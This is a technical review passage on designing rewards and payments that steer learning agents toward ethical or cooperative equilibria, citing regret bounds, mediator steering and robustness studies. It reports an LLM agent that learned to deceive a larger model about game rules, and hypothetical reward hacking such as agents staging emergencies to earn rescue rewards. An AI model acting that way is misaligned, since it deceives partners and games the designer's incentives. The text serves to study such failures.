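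A learner's regret after $T$ rounds is the amount by which its total reward falls short of what the best single action would have earned against the same behaviour by the others:

$$R_i(T) = \max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[u_i(a, a_{-i}^t) - u_i(a_i^t, a_{-i}^t)\Big].$$

A no-regret learner is one whose average regret, $R_i(T)/T$, approaches zero whatever the other agents do. Multiplicative weights, for example, increasingly favours the actions that would have earned the most reward so far, and its regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$.

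Suppose the intended action is strictly dominant with margin $m$, so that it beats every alternative by at least $m$ whatever the others do. Each round in which the learner does something else then adds at least $m$ to its regret against the intended action, and the other rounds add nothing. If it strays in $N$ rounds, $mN \le R_i(T)$, so

$$N \le \frac{R_i(T)}{m}.$$

Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, build their method on this argument.

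In the pond example with an ethical weight of 3.5, helping earns 2.5 if the other agent helps and 0.5 if it doesn't, and ignoring the emergency earns 0. Helping is therefore better by a margin of at least 0.5. A learner whose regret is at most $2\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds has regret of at most 200 after 10,000, so it ignored the emergency in at most 400 of those rounds, or 4%. If the other agent helped every time the learner ignored the emergency, the learner gave up 2.5 in each of those rounds, and the limit falls to 80.

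This is a reason not to choose the smallest weight that works. At a weight of 3.01 the margin is only 0.01, and the bound of 20,000 rounds exceeds the length of a 10,000-round run, so it guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing 4% would take a run of 25 million rounds.

The bound also holds only if the learner eventually stops making mistakes. A Q-learner that picks a random action in 10% of rounds will keep ignoring the emergency in about 5% of rounds, no matter how large the weight is.

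### When the intended behaviour is only an equilibrium

No such bound holds at a weight of 1.5, where there is one equilibrium in which both agents help and another in which both ignore the emergency. Two learners that ignore it in every round have no regret, because each would have lost 1.5 per round by helping alone. Two that always help have no regret either, so the designer can't predict which outcome will occur just from knowing that the agents are no-regret learners.

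More specific assumptions about the learners do allow a prediction, but the predicted behaviour is not always the intended one. Garrido-Merchán analyses a stag hunt in which two hunters get 4 each for catching a stag together, a hare hunter gets 3, and a lone stag hunter gets 1. One agent at a time reconsiders its action, usually choosing the better one but sometimes making a mistake. When mistakes are common, the pair spend 26% of the time hunting stag together and 43% both hunting hares. When mistakes are rare, they both hunt hares 99.995% of the time. They settle on the equilibrium that is safer if the partner errs, even though both would get more by hunting stag together.

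The same calculation for the pond gives a switching point at a weight of 2. At that weight, an agent does equally well by helping or ignoring if its partner is equally likely to do either. With equally rare mistakes, the agents spend 99.995% of the time both ignoring if the weight is 1.5, and the same share both helping if it is 2.5. A designer who knew that the agents learned this way could use a weight just above 2 instead of the 3 that dominance requires.

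No general result can guarantee that independent learners find an equilibrium. *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier proofs that broad classes of deterministic learning rules fail in some games if each agent's updates can't depend on the others' reward functions. The paper also proves that, from any starting point in a finite one-shot game, some sequence of strategy changes leads to a Nash equilibrium without any agent changing its strategy while it is already playing a best response. But this proves only that such a path exists, and it may lead to the wrong equilibrium. At the pond with a weight of 1.5, two agents that start by ignoring are both playing best responses, so neither changes its strategy and both continue to ignore.

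### Regret in Markov games

The bound on dominated actions also holds in Markov games with episodes of fixed length, if regret is measured against the best fixed policy. Suppose that in every state the intended action yields an expected return at least $m$ higher than any alternative, whatever policies the other agents follow, provided the agent follows the intended policy afterwards. If the agent sometimes chooses another action, its mistakes can be corrected one step at a time, starting from the last step, and each correction raises its expected return by at least $m$ times the probability of a mistake at that step. The expected number of mistakes over $T$ episodes is therefore at most $R_i(T)/m$.

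Low regret is much harder to achieve in a Markov game. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, prove that no polynomial-time algorithm gives every agent low regret in all three-player Markov games, even if all the agents run it and its designer knows the game. The same holds for two-player games if the agents' policies depend only on the current state. Both results assume, as is widely believed, that no polynomial-time algorithm can find Nash equilibria in all two-player one-shot games. If the game is unknown, the number of episodes required grows exponentially with the number of players, even without this assumption.

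The proof turns any two-player one-shot game into a Markov game. If an algorithm could quickly produce a sequence of policies with low regret for every agent in the Markov game, those policies would yield an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game. Since this holds even if one program controls all the agents, better coordination between them wouldn't help.

The computational hardness result doesn't apply when the game is known and every agent has a strictly dominant policy. Each agent can then find its dominant policy by fixing the other agents' policies arbitrarily and solving the resulting one-agent problem, whose only optimal policy is the dominant one. An agent that follows this policy has no regret from the first episode.

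This doesn't settle what happens when agents start without knowing the game and all learn at once. Foster and colleagues note that achieving low regret against arbitrary opponents is intractable in general, and other agents can behave very erratically early in learning. Agents could take turns learning while the others kept their policies fixed, so that each faced an ordinary Markov decision process, but a designer who can't choose the learning algorithms can't impose that schedule either.

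### Can an agent ignore the others?

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues are right that an agent with a dominant policy does not need to predict what the other agents will do, but some learning algorithms can still fail to find that policy.

In a single round of the auditing game, complying always earns an agent 1 more than violating. But suppose two Q-learners have violated together long enough that each values violating at 3, its payoff per round. If they then start complying together, each earns 1 per round, and their estimates for complying fall towards 1, so both go back to violating. An agent that happens to comply while the other violates earns 4, which corrects its estimate for complying for a time, but the estimate becomes too low again once both comply.

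The mistake comes from comparing rewards earned under different partner behaviour. Regret compares actions against the same partner behaviour in each round, so no-regret learners avoid it. A designer who expects simpler learners can use a stronger condition than dominance, which is that the worst reward for the intended action exceeds the best reward for any other. The pond meets this condition at a weight of 3.5, since helping earns at least 0.5 and ignoring earns 0. The auditing game would need an extra reward of more than 2 for complying to meet it. Han and colleagues' two-level reward table, which gives 1 for the target action and 0 for everything else, also meets the condition.

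Donating a spare apple in the gathering game nearly meets it, which may be why ordinary independent learners succeeded there with two agents and with five.

### A planner that anticipates learning

A designer can also adjust the rewards while the agents learn. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) introduced a planning agent that watches the others act and gives them extra rewards or penalties to raise their combined original reward, $V$. Standard reinforcement learning doesn't suit the planner well, because the extra rewards and penalties affect $V$ only by changing what the agents learn.

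The planner therefore looks one learning step ahead. It assumes that each agent $i$ changes its policy parameters $\theta_i$ in whichever direction most increases its own total reward, with step size $\eta_i$. Writing $V_i^p$ for the value of the planner's payments to agent $i$ and $\theta_p$ for the planner's own parameters, its update is

$$\Delta\theta_p = \eta_p \sum_i \eta_i \big(\nabla_p \nabla_i V_i^p\big)^{\top} \nabla_i V.$$

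The factor $\nabla_i V$ is the direction in which agent $i$ must change to increase everyone's combined reward. The other factor describes how the planner can alter the way its payments push the agent. The planner thus learns payments that push each agent toward a higher combined reward.

Baumann and colleagues tested this on three two-player games in which mutual cooperation earned each agent 3 and mutual defection earned each 1. When only one agent defected, it earned 4 and its partner 0 in the prisoner's dilemma, 3.5 and 2 in chicken, and 2 and 0 in the stag hunt. The agents began by cooperating a quarter of the time and played 4,000 episodes. In some runs the planner then stopped, and the agents played another 4,000. The table shows the average probability of mutual cooperation over ten runs.

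| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With the planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 4,000 episodes after the planner stopped | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

After the payments stopped, cooperation continued only in the stag hunt, because that is the only one of the three games where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium without payments. In the other two, at least one player learned to defect again.

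Continued intervention can still be small. While cooperation was rare, the planner mostly rewarded it. Once cooperation was common, the planner switched to penalising the occasional defector, which required less intervention, and the amounts it handed out shrank towards zero. A planner that can't collect fines would lose this advantage. When Baumann and colleagues allowed the planner only to move rewards from one player to the other, mutual cooperation remained at 98.9% in chicken but fell to 91.4% in the prisoner's dilemma and 69.2% in the stag hunt. The stag hunt figure has a standard deviation of 45.3 percentage points, which is what seven successes and three complete failures would produce.

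The agents in these games each had a single parameter, and the planner could calculate their expected rewards exactly. When it had to estimate those rewards from play, mutual cooperation dropped to 61.3% in the prisoner's dilemma and 52.2% in chicken, and the planner gave out several times as much reward. The method also worked in a prisoner's dilemma with ten players.

The stag hunt result suggests a way to get two agents to help at the pond with a lower final weight. The designer could start with a weight above 3, wait until both agents help more than 75% of the time, and then lower the weight to 1.5. Helping is then each agent's best response to the other, so gradual learners should keep helping. Learners that keep making mistakes might eventually drift back to ignoring, as in Garrido-Merchán's stag hunt. The planner's objective would also have to change, because the agents' combined individual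 reward is highest when neither helps.

### Steering with payments that shrink

Zhang and colleagues study how little a mediator must pay to steer arbitrary no-regret learners to an equilibrium of its choice. In a one-shot game, the mediator compensates each agent for any deviation by the others, as in Monderer and Tennenholtz's scheme, and adds a small bonus $\alpha$ for playing the target action. The bonus makes the target action strictly dominant with margin $\alpha$, so the bound on dominated actions applies.

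In the pond example with a weight of 1.5, the mediator could pay each agent $\alpha$ for helping and a further 1.5 for helping alone. If each agent's regret over $T$ rounds is at most $2\sqrt{T}$, each ignores the emergency in at most a fraction $2/(\alpha\sqrt{T})$ of rounds. A smaller $\alpha$ costs the mediator less but raises this bound. Setting $\alpha = T^{-1/4}$ makes $\alpha$ and the bound shrink at the same rate as $T$ grows.

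| Rounds | Bonus | Most often an agent can ignore | Most the mediator pays each agent per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 20% | 0.40 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 2% | 0.04 |

These payments come on top of the moral reward of 1.5, which doesn't shrink. Without that reward, both agents helping would not be an equilibrium, and the mediator would have to keep paying each agent about 1 per round. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) similarly reports that in some games without strictly dominant strategies, payments that shrink on average are not enough, even when the mediator can also send the players information. Only constant average payments work in those games.

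Even when the intended behaviour is an equilibrium, total payments have to keep growing. Zhang and colleagues prove that with any fixed budget $B$, learners with regret of at most $2\sqrt{T}$ can stay in a bad equilibrium of a simple coordination game in all but $2B + B^2$ rounds. A budget of 10 would therefore guarantee at most 120 rounds of any other behaviour. The stag hunt result, where temporary payments were enough, is consistent with this because Baumann and colleagues' agents took small steps towards higher reward, whereas this proof allows for any behaviour that keeps regret low, including returning to the bad equilibrium as soon as the budget runs out.

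Games with several steps are harder to steer if the mediator sees only what the agents did, and not what they would have done in situations that didn't arise. It may then have to offer incentives at points the game rarely reaches, and the more rarely the game reaches them, the larger the payments must be. Zhang and colleagues show that no fixed cap on payments is enough for all such games. If the cap can grow with $T$, steering is possible, but the guaranteed rate slows from $T^{-1/4}$ to $T^{-1/8}$. Ignoring constants, reducing the error to 0.1 then takes 100 million rounds instead of 10,000.

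These guarantees are compatible with the hardness result for Markov games because they apply to games represented as a tree of every possible course of play. Learners can achieve low regret efficiently relative to the size of that tree, but the tree for a Markov game can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

### Steering agents whose rewards or learning rules are unknown

A mediator may not know the agents' rewards. Raising the payment for an action until an agent switches to it may reveal little about them, because a no-regret learner also responds to past payments. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead has the mediator choose payments that keep the agent's total reward as low as possible. Both sides do best when the payments cancel the differences between the agent's own rewards, so the mediator can infer those differences from the average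 payments and use them to steer the agent.

*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extends this to games with several steps where the mediator observes only the actual course of play. The mediator learns the agents' incentives, computes its preferred equilibrium and steers the agents there with payments and recommendations. The agents' deviation from that equilibrium shrinks at a rate of about $T^{-1/4}$, and the average payments at about $T^{-1/8}$.

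The result requires agents that keep a separate learning record for each context, a label that the mediator attaches to a round. The mediator can then make an agent start learning from scratch by introducing a new label. An agent that someone else built may not treat labels this way. The learning stage also tests every combination of the agents' deterministic strategies, which comes to about a million for two agents with ten binary decisions each.

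In *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024) assume more about how agents learn, namely that their next policy depends only on their current policy and the current rewards. For a common type of gradient learner, they prove that a mediator with enough time and large enough payments can steer the agents arbitrarily close to the best outcome from any starting policy that gives every action a nonzero probability.

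A mediator that doesn't know the agents' exact learning rule has to infer it while steering them. Huang and colleagues tested this in a stag hunt where the agents learned either slowly or quickly. They compared strategies built for one speed with a strategy that inferred the speed from the agents' behaviour.

| Steering strategy | Slow learners: success rate | Slow learners: cost | Fast learners: success rate | Fast learners: cost |
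|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built for slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Built for fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Infers the speed | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

Wrongly assuming that the agents learn slowly is safer than wrongly assuming that they learn quickly, since it wastes some money but still works. The second mistake reduced success from 99% to 13%, even though the average learning rates differed only modestly, at 0.7 and 1.0.

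Agents may also respond to the steering itself. In a test with ten agents, Huang and colleagues included greedy agents that learned more slowly when payments were high, which prolonged the payments. Each agent could be one of three types, giving 59,049 possible combinations. By choosing payments that would expose the differences, the mediator identified the types almost perfectly within 30 steps, while random payments took more than 300. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) studies the same problem for very large populations of no-regret learners.

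### Language models in social dilemmas

Language models start with habits acquired from human text and earlier training, so they might cooperate more readily than agents trained from scratch. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether such habits survive further training. They trained several open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by self-play, rewarding each agent only for its own results.

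The experiments used a repeated prisoner's dilemma with neutral action names and two games about dividing items. In one of the dividing games, Trust-and-Split, two players split ten coins. Each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange one message each, then say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. Each player averages 50 per round if the coins always go to the player who values them more, and 27.5 if both always ask for everything.

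Every model ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they all began with higher rewards than greedy play would give but lost that advantage during training. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other the truth about their hands but then asked for all the coins.

Piche and colleagues then tried two remedies with a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters. One was to reward each agent for the sum of both players' results. The other, Advantage Alignment, left the rewards alone and changed the learning algorithm. In ordinary training, an action becomes more likely in proportion to its advantage $A_t^1$, a measure of how much better it turned out for the agent than usual. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

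$$A_t^1 + \beta\gamma A_t^2 \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A_k^1,$$

where $A_t^2$ is the partner's advantage and $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term. If the agent has done well recently, training also reinforces actions that benefit the partner. If it has done badly, training reinforces actions that hurt the partner. The agent learns to return cooperation and punish greed.

| Training in Trust-and-Split | Reward against its own kind | Reward against a greedy agent | The greedy agent's reward |
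|---|---|---|---|
| Own results only (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both players' results | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Advantage Alignment was less reliable than its average results suggest. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with a different model, Olmo 3, failed. It did protect agents against learners that tried to exploit them, as a new agent trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate. When Piche and colleagues instead trained a new agent against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, the agent learned to exploit that model after about 50 training steps. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and asked for fewer coins.

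The sum of rewards is the more relevant remedy for a designer who controls only the environment. When both agents trained under it with an ordinary learning algorithm, they earned almost the highest possible reward. It worked less well when one of these agents met another that had trained under the original rewards. An environment that changes everyone's rewards wouldn't produce such an agent, but one could arrive from elsewhere. If it kept learning under the new rewards, it might lose its greedy habits, just as the original models lost their cooperative ones. A designer could test this by adding greedy agents to the redesigned game and continuing to train them.

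## Errors in the designer's model, the agents and the moral rewards

To compute an ethical weight, a designer has to estimate how much reward agents give up by behaving ethically, how reliably they will receive the moral reward and how carefully they optimise. At the smallest weight that works, agents are almost indifferent between ethical and unethical behaviour, so even a small error in these estimates can lead them to behave unethically. A larger weight protects against larger errors, but it also strengthens the agents' incentive to follow any mistake in the moral rewards.

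### Ties and near-optimal agents

In *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) study these errors for a single learner. A leader adds rewards to certain states, within a budget, and a follower then chooses the policy that earns it the most. In one example, the follower can walk to a goal worth 3 or to a goal worth 2, and the leader can add up to 1 on the way to the second. If the leader adds the full 1, both routes are worth 3. Standard methods count this as a success because they assume that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. But if the follower goes to the first goal, the leader gets nothing. With a budget of 1.01, the leader could avoid the tie.

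The general remedy is an interior allocation, which lies inside the region of allocations that make a given policy optimal. Ties with other policies can occur at the region's edge. An interior allocation has margin $c$ if the policy stays optimal after any change to the added rewards that totals at most $c$. The leader then gets its best payoff however the follower breaks ties, even if the follower misperceives the added rewards by a total of less than $c$. Such an allocation exists exactly when the leader can reach its best payoff without spending the whole budget. If none exists, no optimal allocation is safe against ties.

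Some followers settle for a policy that is only nearly optimal. Let $b$ be the gap between the follower's best return and the highest return of any deterministic policy that isn't a best response. If the follower accepts anything within $\delta$ of its best return, an interior allocation still gives the leader at least a fraction

$$1 - \frac{\delta}{b}$$

of its best payoff. The proof treats any policy as a mixture of deterministic ones. Putting a share $\lambda$ on inferior policies costs the follower at least $\lambda b$, so the share can be at most $\delta/b$. (The same reasoning gave the earlier result that an agent with a tolerance of 0.1 and a margin of 2 could ignore 5% of emergencies.)

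Wu and colleagues tested this in simulations where a defender places decoys to lure an attacker away from real targets. On a 6-by-6 grid, the standard method put rewards of 1.946 and 1.774 on two decoys, and the interior allocation put 2.122 and 1.869. Both gave the defender a payoff of 0.433 if the attacker optimised perfectly and broke ties in the defender's favour. Against an attacker that accepted any return within 0.001 of its best, the standard method guaranteed the defender only 0.107, compared with 0.379 for the interior allocation. Against a very erratic attacker, the defender's payoff was about 0.001 with either method, and a defender who knew exactly how erratic the attacker was could do no better.

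The leader in these results cares only about the states where it places rewards. An ethical designer often also cares how an agent reaches a state. Suppose two equally short routes lead to the bin in the civility game, and one crosses a neighbour's flower bed. No reward at the bin can make the agent prefer the other route. For cases like this, Wu and colleagues require the follower's whole reward function to have a margin that makes its best response unique. They leave open when a leader can achieve that.

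### From one follower to several

Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the leader's problem to many followers, each paid for its own actions. They assume that no follower's action affects another's state or reward, so each follower still faces a single-agent problem and only the leader's payoff depends on all the followers. They also assume that followers break ties in the leader's favour. Their algorithm converges to a stationary point, where no small change improves the design, but a very different design might be better.

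At the pond the followers do affect one another, so one agent's mistakes can reduce the other's margin. At an ethical weight of 1.5, helping beats ignoring by 0.5 if the partner always helps, but by only $0.5 - 2p$ if the partner ignores with probability $p$. Suppose both agents start by helping, and each then ignores as often as a tolerance of 0.03 allows. With a perfect partner, an agent can ignore $0.03/0.5 = 6\%$ of the time. But once the partner also ignores 6% of the time, the margin falls to 0.38 and the agent can ignore 7.9% of the time. This continues until both ignore 10% of the time. At a tolerance of 0.04, the rate keeps rising until both agents ignore every emergency.

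The slide cannot happen at a weight of 3.5, where helping is dominant. The margin is at least 0.5 whatever the partner does, so an agent with a tolerance of 0.04 ignores at most 8% of emergencies. If both agents start by helping, the share they ignore settles at about 1.6%. The one-follower guarantee therefore still holds when the intended behaviour is strictly dominant, provided that $b$ is the smallest margin across all partner behaviour. When the behaviour is only an equilibrium, the designer also has to allow for the partners' errors.

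### Three errors at the pond

Suppose the designer notices a fraction $d$ of rescues, the agents weigh their own costs $k$ times as heavily as the designer assumed, and they accept anything within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If the partner ignores the emergency, helping beats ignoring by $dw - 3k$. This has to exceed $\varepsilon$, so

$$w > \frac{3k + \varepsilon}{d}.$$

| Error | Weight must exceed |
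|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| The designer notices helping 80% of the time | 3.75 |
| Agents weigh their own costs 20% more than assumed | 3.6 |
| Agents accept anything within 0.1 of the best | 3.1 |
| All three | 4.625 |

Even the last figure only prevents an agent from always ignoring the emergency. To keep an agent from ignoring more than 5% of emergencies when its partner never helps, the designer needs a margin of 2, which requires a weight of 7 when all three errors are present.

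If a designer overlooks imperfect detection, the moral reward still encourages helping, but less strongly. With 80% detection, a weight of 3.01 works like a weight of 2.41, so helping is no longer dominant, but it is still the best response to a partner that helps at least 30% of the time. The designer can allow for the error in advance without raising the average reward, since a reward of 3.75 for 80% of rescues averages 3 per rescue.

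Detection that varies with the situation is harder to allow for. If the second agent is usually the witness, the designer might notice 95% of joint rescues but only half of those by a lone helper. Helping is dominant only if it is the best response even for a lone helper, so the weight must exceed 6. A designer who measured detection while both agents were helping would choose a weight of about 3.2, which is too low. False reports also raise the required weight. If the designer notices 80% of rescues but also rewards 10% of agents that ignored the emergency, the weight must exceed $3/0.7 \approx 4.3$.

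The designer can try to learn the agents' costs from their behaviour. In *Soft-Bellman Equilibrium in Affine Markov Games*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023) infer rewards from the play of agents that favour better actions without always choosing the best. In a game where two predators chase one prey, the mismatch between predicted and observed policies, measured by a standard statistical divergence, was at least 100 times smaller with their method than with one that ignored how the players' rewards depend on one another. A designer at the pond would likewise need to know what an agent's partner was doing before inferring the agent's costs from how often it helped.

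*Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025) goes further by choosing incentives that make different types of agent behave differently. At the pond, the designer could pair an agent with a partner that never helps and set the weight at 3.3. An agent that counts the cost of helping alone as 3 would then help, but one that counts it as 3.6 would not.

The method assumes that agents respond to the current incentive as well as they can. An agent that expected the trial to determine later rewards might withhold help to get a higher weight. In mechanism design, a scheme is incentive compatible if agents gain nothing by misreporting. Garrido-Merchán equates reward hacking, where an agent earns reward in ways the designer didn't intend, with a failure of incentive compatibility.

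### Why not use a very large weight?

A very large weight would cover all these errors, and agents that optimise perfectly would still do their own tasks as well as morality allows. But Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues worry about excessive weights, which is reasonable for agents whose tolerance grows with the size of their rewards.

In the civility game, the learner's best-ethical policy has a combined return of $0.59 + 2.4w$. If the learner is satisfied with 95% of the best return, it may never use the bin at the published weight of $w = 0.71$, because leaving the garbage out of the bin earns 2.27, against 2.294 for the best-ethical policy. A weight above 0.75 rules that out. Above about 9.6, the agent can waste a step after using the bin and still earn 95% of the best return. Above about 33, it can use the bin and then never walk to its destination, because its whole individual task is worth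 less than 5% of the total.

The range between 0.75 and 9.6 is wide, so this designer could safely choose a weight several times the minimum. The range will be narrower in games where the individual task involves many small decisions. There was some evidence of this in the five-agent gathering game, where agents lost individual return at weights of 5 and above for little ethical gain.

### Agents that hedge

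Agents may also protect themselves against one another's mistakes. Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, define an equilibrium for agents that do so. Each agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case payoff when the others may deviate from equilibrium by up to a distance $r$:

$$\pi_i \in \arg\max_{\rho_i}\; \min_{\sigma \in B_r(\pi_{-i})} U_i(\rho_i, \sigma).$$

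Here $U_i$ is agent $i$'s expected payoff, and $B_r(\pi_{-i})$ contains every joint behaviour of the other agents within distance $r$ of $\pi_{-i}$. At $r = 0$ this is a Nash equilibrium. When $r$ is very large, each agent prepares for the worst possible behaviour by the others.

In an example from Lanzetti and colleagues, a self-driving car approaches a family waiting to cross the road. The car keeping its speed while the family waits is a Nash equilibrium, but if the family crosses anyway, the car gets −50 and the family −100. If both sides prepare for the worst, the car stops and the family still waits. At an intermediate $r$, the car slows down while the family waits. They prove that such equilibria exist whenever Nash equilibria are guaranteed to exist, and that finding one is no harder in the worst case than finding a Nash equilibrium. In their experiments, hedging often raised every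 agent's payoff.

At the pond, hedging can have the opposite effect. Let $r$ be the largest change in the partner's probability of helping that an agent guards against. If both agents are meant to help, a helper gets $w - 1 - 2r$ in the worst case, so both helping is a robust equilibrium only if $w$ is at least $1 + 2r$. Both ignoring is a robust equilibrium at any $r$ if $w$ is below 3. At a weight of 1.5, if agents guard against a change of more than 25 percentage points, the only remaining equilibrium is for both to ignore the emergency. A weight above 3 makes helping the best choice at every level of caution.

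Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, train agents in Markov games to give extra weight to bad outcomes and to choose better actions more often than worse ones, though not always the best. The resulting policies change smoothly when payoff estimates change, whereas a Nash equilibrium can change abruptly after a tiny error. In tests, these agents did about as well with their usual partners as agents trained towards Nash equilibria, and much better with unfamiliar ones.

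The smoothness also means that nothing special happens when helping becomes dominant. Leave caution aside and suppose that each agent at the pond helps with probability

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2q - 3 + w)}},$$

where $q$ on the right is the partner's probability of helping. Each agent then helps 28% of the time at a weight of 1.5, 84% at 3 and 98% at 5. A designer facing such agents has to decide how many missed rescues are acceptable, because no finite weight prevents them all.

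Both kinds of equilibrium address errors about what other agents will do, but neither corrects a mistake in the rewards. They also depend on how agents choose, which the designer of the environment can't control. The designer can only take hedging into account when setting the weight.

### Wrong moral rewards

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues concede that no choice of weight corrects a mistaken moral reward. They are concerned about a malicious designer and recommend that an ethics expert oversee any real application, but an honest designer can also get the moral reward wrong.

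Suppose the designer at the pond rewards agents for entering the water, because this is easier to observe than a rescue. If going in and coming straight out takes less effort than bringing the person back, both agents will do that. Dominance makes this worse, because each agent will do it whatever its partner does. The margin meant to keep rescue the best response despite errors now keeps agents choosing the useless swim.

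A reward for real rescues can go wrong too, if agents are able to create emergencies. Suppose an agent with no partner nearby can push someone into the pond at no cost to itself and then carry out the rescue. Each time, it gains $w - 3$. This becomes profitable at exactly the weight where helping becomes dominant. The designer can add an ethical penalty $n$ for pushing, which (ignoring discounting) changes the gain to

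$$w(1 - n) - 3.$$

If $n$ is at least 1, an agent never gains by pushing someone in. If $n$ is 0.5, it gains at any weight above 6. With that penalty, a weight of 5 gives agents no reason to push people in, so the flaw in the moral rewards stays hidden. Raising the weight to 7, the figure needed earlier to cover the three errors, reduces the risk from those errors but makes pushing worthwhile.

The designer may be able to catch such mistakes in the multi-agent procedure, because it computes the target policies before the weight. The designer can show people what the agents would do and correct the moral rewards before any agent learns from them. This works for a small grid, but in the five-agent game people could inspect only a sample of the behaviour, which might not include a rare but serious fault.

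### Would the behaviour outlast the reward?

A deeper objection is that an agent that helps because it is rewarded for helping hasn't become more ethical. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a single reward hides moral trade-offs and encourages agents to exploit whatever it measures. They want researchers to treat ethics as dispositions, meaning relatively stable habits that persist when incentives, partners or circumstances change. They propose testing for such habits by reversing an agent's incentives or swapping its partners.

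A dominant policy has an advantage in the partner test, because when the weight is above 3, helping is the best response to any partner. It has no advantage in the incentive test, because ignoring becomes dominant again if the designer removes the moral reward. An agent that keeps learning then has an incentive to stop helping, just as agents in the prisoner's dilemma stopped cooperating once the planner's payments ended.

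One of the remedies that Ghasemi and Crowley discuss is to train an agent to stay close to a "virtue prior", a policy that represents good habits. The agent maximises its reward minus $\lambda$ times the mean squared difference between its own action probabilities and the prior's. At the pond, take a prior that always helps, a partner that never does, and no moral reward. An agent that ignores with probability $p$ then maximises

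$$-3(1 - p) - \lambda p^2,$$

which gives $p = 3/(2\lambda)$ when $\lambda$ is at least 1.5. At $\lambda = 30$ the agent ignores 5% of emergencies. It would keep helping after the designer had withdrawn every payment, which no ethical weight can achieve.

But $\lambda$ works much like an ethical weight. Someone has to choose it, and a prior can be as mistaken as a moral reward. Ghasemi and Crowley acknowledge that good priors are hard to construct for complex problems, and that the existing experiment used a highly simplified, single-agent setting. They also ask whether any such method can avoid turning ethical guidance back into a single number, and suggest that the difficulty may lie in standard reinforcement learning itself.

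The designer can reply that $\lambda$ belongs to the agent's learning algorithm. When third parties build the agents, an owner who wants more individual reward can set $\lambda$ to zero, just as an owner can reverse the ranking in a lexicographic learner. The designer can then influence the agents only through the environment's rewards.

This is a good reason to use incentives, but the objection that the behaviour will end when they do still stands. A designer who relies on moral rewards has to keep providing them, or at least keep agents expecting them. In some settings, the designer also has other options. A designer who controls entry to the environment could require each agent to pass the partner and incentive tests first. An owner could still change the agent afterwards, so the tests could only supplement the moral reward.
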